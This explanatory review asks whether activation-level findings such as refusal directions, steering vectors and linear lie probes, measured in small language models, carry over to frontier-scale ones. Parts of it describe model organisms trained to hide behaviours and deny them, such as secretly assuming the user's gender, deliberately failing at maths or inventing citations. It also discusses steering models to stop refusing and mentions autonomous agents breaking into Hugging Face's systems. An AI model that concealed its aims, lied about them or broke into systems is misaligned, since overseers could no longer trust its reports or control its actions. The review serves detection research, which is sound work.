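# Do activation-level alignment findings from small language models hold in frontier-scale models?

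## What activation-level findings are and what it means for one to hold at scale

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Activations matter to it because a model's words can mislead, since a lie and an honest denial can be the same sentence. Researchers train classifiers on activations to detect lying. They also alter activations while a model runs, for instance to make it refuse a request or stop refusing, and compare the activations of different models to see what each has learned.

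Most of this work used models much smaller than the leading ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that most evidence on lie detectors comes from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A small model studied to learn about such a large one is a small-model proxy. How far to trust it depends on exactly what has grown and what one expects to carry over.

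### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described their inner workings in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later research uses that description. Each token enters the network as a vector. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running total, the original vector plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. The number of layers is the model's depth. The length of the vector is its width, which Elhage and colleagues put at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

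Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear operations, so researchers look for information in directions rather than in single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect the twelfth number in one model's stream to correspond to the twelfth number in another's, even if the two models have the same width.

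### Reading, changing and describing activations

A probe reads a model's activations. The most common kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. Researchers can also change activations by adding a steering vector to the residual stream during a run, then observe the effect on the output. Findings about representation geometry describe how activations relate to one another, for example which inputs produce nearby activations, or the angle between the directions for two concepts.

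The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means. To find one for refusal, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, usually halfway through the network, and subtracted one average from the other. Writing μ₁ and μ₀ for the two averages, the direction is

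r = μ₁ − μ₀, scaled to length one: r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The same direction can serve as a probe. The score of a new activation x is its projection on r̂, and the probe flags x if the score exceeds a threshold t, for which the midpoint between the two averages is a natural choice:

s(x) = r̂ · x, with t = r̂ · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the stream:

x′ = x + α m r̂

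Here α is the strength and m is the typical length of a residual-stream vector in that model, which Armstrong and colleagues measured as the median on ordinary text. Including m means that a given α changes the vector by roughly the same proportion in different models. The opposite operation, ablation, removes the part of x along the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

In a toy model with a width of two, two harmless requests produce the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). Two harmful requests produce (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless requests score 0.8 and 2.0, the harmful ones score 5.8 and 7.0, and the midpoint threshold is 3.9. A new request at (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the probe flags it. Adding 5r̂ to the average harmless activation moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the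 average harmful activation. If the later layers use this direction to decide whether to refuse, the model will now refuse a harmless request. Otherwise the output will hardly change, so a direction that works well as a probe may not work well as a steering vector.

Two measures of a probe's quality recur in this field. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a fixed threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both. In the toy model AUROC is 1, since both harmful requests outscore both harmless ones. But at a threshold of 8 the probe flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Balanced accuracy can therefore be at chance even when the probe's scores separate the two classes. Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran the Apollo probe, a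 linear probe from earlier work, on models trained to lie. AUROC was 0.75, a moderate signal, but balanced accuracy was 0.52 at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

Those lying models are model organisms, which researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on that flaw. One of them treats its user as a woman. It chooses feminine word forms when it translates the user's diary-like sentences into French, but when asked directly, it denies having any idea of the user's gender.

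### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" usually means parameter count, but several other properties change with it at different rates. Across the models in the table below, parameter count varies by a factor of almost two thousand, while depth varies by a factor of little more than three.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28 | Armstrong and colleagues |
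| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 28 | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 46 | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 80 | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | Moonshot AI |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a mixture-of-experts model, which spreads its additional parameters across 896 separate sub-networks, or experts. A router selects 16 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, about one and a half times as many as Llama-3.1-70B uses on every token. The model's width is 7,168, so a probe reads a vector no longer than those that much smaller models produce, although two neighbouring tokens may have passed through largely different experts.

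The largest open models have also changed the residual stream. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 connects its layers through "attention residuals", which weight the contributions of earlier layers by a computed importance score, and that DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path. The plain running sum that Elhage and colleagues described only approximates the residual stream in such models, and a researcher who wants "the activation at layer 40" has to decide which quantity to record.

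Bigger models also differ in training. They have usually seen more data, and nearly every model in wide use has been trained further for chat and, more recently, for reasoning, in which it writes out its working before it answers. Researchers probing a reasoning model must choose which tokens to read, a choice that older probe studies did not have to make. Cooney and colleagues averaged the Apollo probe's score over the reply and left the reasoning out. Numerical precision can vary with size too. Armstrong and colleagues rounded weights to four bits only in their two largest models. A scale sweep, one measurement repeated on models of different sizes, is most informative within a single family, where at least the data and training recipe are similar, but it still cannot separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of width and depth.

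Parameter count is also a poor guide to capability. Cooney and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B Reasoning, a model about a thirtieth of its size. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* page gives a release date of December 2024 and lists the model as one without reasoning, while its *Qwen3.5 2B* page dates the smaller model to March 2026. Larger models show the same pattern. Qwen3.5 27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting on the company's index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). By August, its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored one point below two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026).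 The index combines many tests into one number, so a 27-billion-parameter model may well know fewer facts than a model sixty times larger with nearly the same score.

The gap between size and capability matters for activation research because Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many published model organisms, gives unreliable reports about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four hidden traits that it did not have, it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so on 2.5% or fewer. A lie probe that fails on a Llama-based model organism may have failed because the model does not clearly represent its own flaw, and a more capable model less than half the size could give a different result. Cooney and colleagues therefore plot their results for 31 models against the capability index rather than parameter count.

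Artificial Analysis calls open models tiny up to 4 billion parameters, small up to 40 billion, medium up to 150 billion and large above that. Here, "tiny" has the same meaning, and "mid-size" covers everything from 4 to 150 billion. "Frontier-scale" refers to the leading closed models and to open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. For closed models, the label is based on rank because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

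### Who can look inside the largest models

Outsiders also almost never see the activations of closed models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank levels of access from the reply text, to the probabilities of words, to the hidden layers, which are opened one by one from the output inward. Companies resist giving deeper access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. Their fears have some basis, since people have used even ordinary paid access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

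In a lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues found that a simulated auditor did measurably worse without access to a model's internals. As they gave the auditor more hidden layers, the decisive gain came with the first. Further layers added little, and they did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the training data. Even this research about access to frontier models had to use mid-size ones; the four models tested had between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

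The nearest public evidence therefore comes from open-weight models of roughly one to three trillion parameters, which have existed only since July 2025, when Moonshot AI released the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with a download size of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). These models are good but imperfect stand-ins for closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, and Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3* announcement places the model behind the strongest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

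Activation-level work on frontier-scale models takes a lot of hardware and storage, even when the weights are open. The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter reasoning model, to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into items from a learned dictionary. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that each copy of the model needed eight GPUs, and that the activations of a single layer on three billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes. By comparison, Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the same technique used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. These hardware and storage requirements largely explain why so many published sweeps end near 70 billion parameters.

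### Four questions about whether a finding holds

When a finding has been measured at several model sizes, we say it *held* if the effect stays as strong or grows with scale, *weakened* if the effect shrinks or takes a more complex method to detect, and *reversed* if the effect disappears or changes sign. These verdicts are useful only if the finding is stated precisely, because four questions are often confused: whether the phenomenon exists in the larger model, whether the method still detects it, whether the effect is the same size, and whether the same vector still works.

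Existence is the hardest to settle, since a null result can mean either that the probe failed or that there was nothing to detect. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to give that answer without holding any belief about the sky's color. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a probe that detects no lie in such a model could be right.

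The other explanation is that the signal is present but the method misses it. Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues then got probes to work well in the same setting by training them on far more data (163,016 labelled transcripts) and giving them activations from several layers and many tokens at once. In one test, these probes separated a model's true hidden goal from false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Sometimes changing the layer is enough. Armstrong and colleagues could steer refusal using a direction taken from the middle layer in nine of their eleven models. In Mistral-7B the direction had only a weak effect, and in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, it worked only when they took it from three quarters of the way through the network. If they had tested only the middle layer, refusal steering would have appeared to fail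 in their largest model.

The effect of the same tool can appear with scale on one benchmark and stay about level on another. Armstrong and colleagues also built a "correctness direction" and chose among candidate answers by projecting each onto it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 37% to 34% and raised that of Qwen2.5-72B from 58% to 93%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gain was 43 points in the smaller model and 39 in the larger. Steering is harder to compare across models because they differ in sensitivity. The strength needed to make a model refuse half of all harmless requests ranged from 0.1 in Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so a comparison at one fixed strength would mostly have measured that difference.

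There is no reason to expect the vector itself to work unchanged in another model. Suppose a second toy model is identical to the first except that its whole residual stream is rotated by 90 degrees. Every distance and angle is the same, and its refusal direction is just as effective, but that direction is now (−0.8, 0.6). The old one, (0.6, 0.8), is at right angles to it and picks up none of the refusal signal. If the two models have different widths, the old vector cannot even be added to the new model's stream. Researchers can instead learn a map from one stream to the other. With a linear map fitted on ordinary questions, Armstrong and colleagues recovered on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. After they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data for the map, they recovered 102%. The refusal direction did have a counterpart in the other models,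 and the lower figure came from a map fitted without the relevant kind of prompt.

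## Why a direction might survive or change as networks grow

Armstrong and colleagues ran their refusal experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is almost forty times larger. To expect a refusal direction in a model that large, one needs an explanation of why networks form directions that holds at any size. There are several arguments of this kind, but also arguments that a direction will split, bend or lose its effect as the network grows.

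### Why training should produce directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to the 2022 report *Toy Models of Superposition* and count 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 alone. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction. Most papers rely on the weak version, that some concepts are directions. This version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept without a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for each claim. By that standard, a truth direction found in an 8-billion-parameter model is evidence about that model,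 and extending the finding to a larger model requires further argument.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, supply one. They assume that each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male, and that a context settles some of these and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The model turns the context into a vector f and holds a vector g for each possible next word. The log of the odds between two words is then f times the difference of their vectors. Suppose the model has learned the odds correctly, and the odds of male against female do not depend on the other concepts. Then for every context that leaves gender open,

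f · [g(king) − g(queen)] = f · [g(man) − g(woman)]

Within the space that these contexts span, the two differences must be the same vector, and that vector is the gender direction.

Real concepts are rarely so independent, and Jiang and colleagues' second proof does not require them to be. With the context vectors held fixed and the task simplified, it shows that gradient descent, the basic method of training networks, makes all the difference vectors for a concept parallel. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also derives linearity from next-token prediction. It shows that a model's representations approximate a linear transformation of the hidden concepts' probabilities given the text.

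These premises depend on the training task and how well the model has learned it, not on width or depth. A larger model predicts text better, so it should meet them at least as well. Directions should therefore exist at every size, and differences taken from different word pairs should align at least as closely in the larger model.

However, the proofs by Jiang and colleagues apply only to the final layer, where the model turns activations into output words. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Alignment researchers usually take their directions from these middle layers, but why the linear structure is clearest there is an open problem.

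A behaviour may also have more than one direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. If that is common, finding a different vector in a larger model does not mean the model represents the behaviour differently. The underlying features could still be unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if features occur in rich enough combinations, any rival set that is efficient in its size and in the number of features it uses per input must use at least twice as many features to describe some inputs.

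### Superposition and the effect of width

A residual stream of width d has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model needs to represent far more concepts than that. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a model must fit more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, into at most a few thousand dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

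Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

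In general, if feature j has direction w_j and strength z_j, a linear probe along w_i reads

w_i · x = z_i + Σ z_j (w_i · w_j), summing over all j other than i

The sum is interference from the other features, and its size depends on the cosines between directions. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of the other vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.011 at width 8,192.

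Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions add up like random errors, so their sum has a standard deviation of √(100/d). The table gives the AUROC of a probe that detects one more feature of strength 1. The last column shows the interference if all 100 overlaps were of typical size and had the same sign.

| Width | Typical cosine | Typical interference | AUROC | Interference if all overlaps align |
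|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| 7,168 (Kimi K3) | 0.012 | 0.12 | above 0.999 | 1.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.11 | above 0.999 | 1.1 |

Trained directions are not random, but they must still overlap when features far outnumber the d dimensions, with at least one pair having a cosine of about 1/√d or more. In four model families ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. They measured the output vectors of tokens, though, not concepts in the middle layers. They also argue that this shrinking overlap helps explain why larger models predict text better, but Shi and colleagues regard that mechanism as still unproven.

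A larger model might use its extra width to represent more features. If it is sixteen times as wide and has sixteen times as many features active at once, the interference is the same as in the smaller model. The total number of stored features matters much less. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this number can grow exponentially with width while linear probes still work. But they require a probe to be accurate for every combination of k active features, including those whose overlaps all align, and this requires the width to grow almost as fast as k². In the table, aligned interference exceeds the signal even at width 8,192. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC could therefore still fail on rare inputs or on inputs chosen to defeat it.

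The benefit of width also seems to stop growing well before frontier scale. Liu and colleagues observe that models have grown from 70 to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers. Kimi K3 put its extra parameters into experts, and its width is slightly below 8,192. Reduced interference is therefore a reason to expect better probes in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a tiny one, but it gives little reason to expect further improvement in a model with trillions of parameters.

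### When one direction becomes several

A wider network can also use its extra dimensions to represent finer distinctions. In the toy models that Shi and colleagues review, a network gives some features their own dimensions, makes others share dimensions and drops the rest. A small model might then have one direction for harmful requests where a wider one has separate directions for weapons, fraud, malware and self-harm. A difference in means over a mixed set of prompts would yield the average of these four directions. If they are perpendicular and equally common, that average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a probe along it picks up half the signal against the same noise. A researcher whose harmful prompts were all about weapons would get a probe that misses fraud entirely.

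*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a hint of such refinement. In the smallest Qwen2 model, moving an activation from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output smoothly, while moving between unrelated prompts changed it suddenly. This difference between similar and unrelated prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. That is consistent with larger models making finer distinctions, but it does not show that any one direction has split.

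Some concepts need more than one dimension in models of any size. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle both in GPT-2 small, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, and in Mistral 7B. A probe can pick out a single day, but no single vector moves every day to the next. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and each day is 51.4 degrees further round, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector to Thursday, at 154 degrees, gives a point at 136 degrees, which is back towards Wednesday.

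The circle exists in both the small model and the larger one, so growth did not create it. Researchers have found other curved shapes in mid-size models, such as a spiral for numbers in Llama 3 8B and one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Nobody knows how common they are. They would matter for alignment if models also represented traits such as dishonesty as curves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes from tests on Llama 2 7B that steering is unreliable where a straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

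### Self-repair in deeper networks

Depth matters most for steering and ablation, because every layer after an intervention can respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up such a layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from rescaling. Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and the network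 adjusts that vector to a standard length before using it, which amplifies whatever is left.

Adding a vector to a network's activations can also have little effect on the output until the change is large enough. When Janiak and colleagues gradually moved an early activation from its value on one prompt to its value on an unrelated prompt, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models. Depth may not be the cause, since the Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers.

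*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracks how a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly removing noise, corrects a push to its activations across layers. After a push at layer 6, a probe's readings returned almost to their original values by the final layers, unless the push was extreme.

A network that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress interference without suppressing the features themselves. If it does, a push along a real feature should survive better than a push in an arbitrary direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned early activations towards one concept, such as gender or wealth, or towards a mixture of two, and measured how far they had to turn before the late layers responded strongly. They had to turn further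 for mixtures than for pure concepts, as the theory predicts. But the preference for pure concepts is slight. For two equally sensitive concepts, an even mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push that either concept needs alone, where p = 2 means no preference. Their typical value of p, about 2.3, makes the push only 5% larger. A steering vector that blends several finer concepts would therefore lose little to this effect alone.

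Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*) describe the correction in terms of basins, regions into which the layers pull nearby activations. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusal and another for compliance. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. If this picture is right, steering takes full effect only when the push is strong enough to move the activation into another basin, and weaker pushes fade over the following layers. A deeper network might then need a stronger push without being any less steerable.

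Models can also recover while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models off topic and counted the replies in which a model stopped, started again and improved its answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of replies, and the four smaller models did it in under 1%. The 70B model had 47 layers left after the intervention, compared with 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the extra layers may not explain the gap. The restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text already written, because the 70B model corrected itself more often (7% to 13.5% of cases) when it was given an off-topic opening and no steering. McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

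### Concepts that small models lack

A direction can survive growth only if the small model already represents the concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, distinguishes concepts that a model does not represent, which no method can steer, from those it represents in a form that a difference in means cannot use. Across five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, levelling off after 2.8 billion. Nadaf also found that steering worked best on tasks a model could already do unaided. Recognising a safety test, or keeping up a deception over many steps, may take abilities that a tiny model lacks. Failing to find a direction for either in such a model would be almost no evidence about a frontier-scale one.

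### What a scale sweep should find

These arguments lead to three predictions:

- Linear probes for a given concept should get cleaner with width. Within one model family, AUROC should rise towards 1 as the residual stream widens and then level off, with little difference between models of equal width.
- Behaviours should take up more dimensions. Researchers should have to remove more perpendicular directions to abolish a behaviour in a larger model, and a probe trained on one kind of example should do worse on other kinds.
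- A push of fixed relative strength at a single early layer should have less effect when more layers follow it. A push strong enough to cross the threshold should still work about as well as in a small model.

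## Simple lie probes tested on models of many sizes

Much of the evidence on whether linear probes improve as models grow comes from lie detection. The work began with a narrower question: do a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones? Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes (x⁺) and one answering no (x⁻). The probe gives each statement a probability p of being true, and training makes this quantity small on average over all pairs:

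[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The minimum term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth behave this way. But these probes often failed on new kinds of statement, so they may have found a feature that only correlates with truth.

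### Truth directions in Llama 2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used short, easy statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the models' activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" was the reverse of the direction for "smaller than". In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false statements for both kinds of comparison.

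Such a plot could miss a weak truth direction in the 7B model, so probes give better evidence. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one topic and tested them on others, and the probes generalised better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The probes were detecting more than how likely the text was. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. On some datasets of this kind, probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance.

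Steering results were less uniform. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved, from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). With a direction found by logistic regression on city statements and their negations, the effect rose from 0.33 in the 13B model to 0.61 in the 70B model. The difference in means on the same statements gave a much larger effect in the 13B model (0.85) and a similar one in the 70B model (0.81).

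Truth directions therefore held across three sizes of one model family and became more general as the models got larger. But the statements were all uncontroversial, so the direction might equally represent whether a statement is commonly believed.

### From false statements to lies

A model can read a false statement without lying, so in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained their probe. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same partial reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the", which stops before it becomes true or false. They then train a logistic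 regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The resulting classifier is called the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research, the lab that developed it.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealed insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed across all replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

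Cooney and colleagues do not explain why this matters so much, but pooling gives long replies more weight. Suppose that 95 ordinary replies have 400 tokens each, scoring near 0, and five have ten tokens each, scoring between 2 and 3. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.13% of the total, so the pooled threshold is near 0. It flags all five short replies, which is 5% of ordinary replies instead of the intended 1%. A correct threshold would be close to 3 and would catch fewer lies. The error does not affect AUROC.

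### Prompted lying in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues then tested simple lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the broadest sweep so far. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. The model answered each question again after a prompt encouraging honesty, and again after one that induced a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. There were 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep lying if challenged. The test set contained about 5,000 replies.

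They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe works as described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new, reads activations after a follow-up question. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and record the activations at its "yes" or "no". They train the probe on questions about which country a city is in, with the model told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Because honest models and stubborn liars both answer "no", the probe cannot rely on the word alone.
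- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the two answers.
- The judge is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

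Cooney and colleagues trained the first three detectors separately for each model, choosing the best layer and classifier type where applicable. The sweep therefore tests whether the same procedure works at every model size, rather than whether a single vector does.

All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the Artificial Analysis capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. It would be 1 if the more capable of any two models always had the higher accuracy, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. Grouping the published scores into three bands gives these median balanced accuracies:

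| Capability index | Models | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 23–39 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 42–54 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The Apollo probe improves only from the lowest band to the middle one, while the Did-You-Lie probe keeps improving after that. Part of the judge's trend can be explained more simply by whether the models write out their reasoning. The judge's three lowest scores in the table, 0.53 to 0.60, came from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't. For these models, the judge saw only a wrong answer, which could have been an honest mistake.

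These correlations are with capability, and the low band consists mostly of older models, so better training could account for much of the trend. Comparisons within a model family come closer to isolating size:

| Family | Total parameters (billions) | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, 27, 35, 122 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
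| Gemma 3 | 12, 27 | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| gpt-oss | 20, 120 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

Within a family, accuracy tends to rise with size at first, but it does not improve steadily beyond about 14 to 27 billion parameters. The 35B and 122B Qwen3.5 models are mixtures of experts that use only 3 and 10 billion parameters per token, so by that measure the 27B model is the largest of the four. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 scored 0.89 with the Apollo probe, the same as Qwen3.5 4B, which is 250 times smaller.

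Differences between individual models can also change with the probe's training data. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied data, its accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. A gap of 0.1 between a small model and a large one is therefore weak evidence that size matters. Detection of prompted lies still worked in models with up to a trillion parameters, but it did not become reliable. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the sweep, the best single-layer detector apart from the judge reached only 0.91 after extensive tuning.

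### Models trained to lie

A model that conceals an aim it acquired in training is a harder and more worrying case than one that lies because its prompt tells it to. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. All 13 deny their hidden behavior when asked. Some invent academic citations, some deliberately fail at mathematics when the question is in English, and some secretly assume that the user is a man or a woman.

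To give a model a hidden behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions. Another model edited the replies for consistency. The researchers then trained the first model on the questions and edited replies, without the system prompt, so that it behaved as if the prompt were still there.

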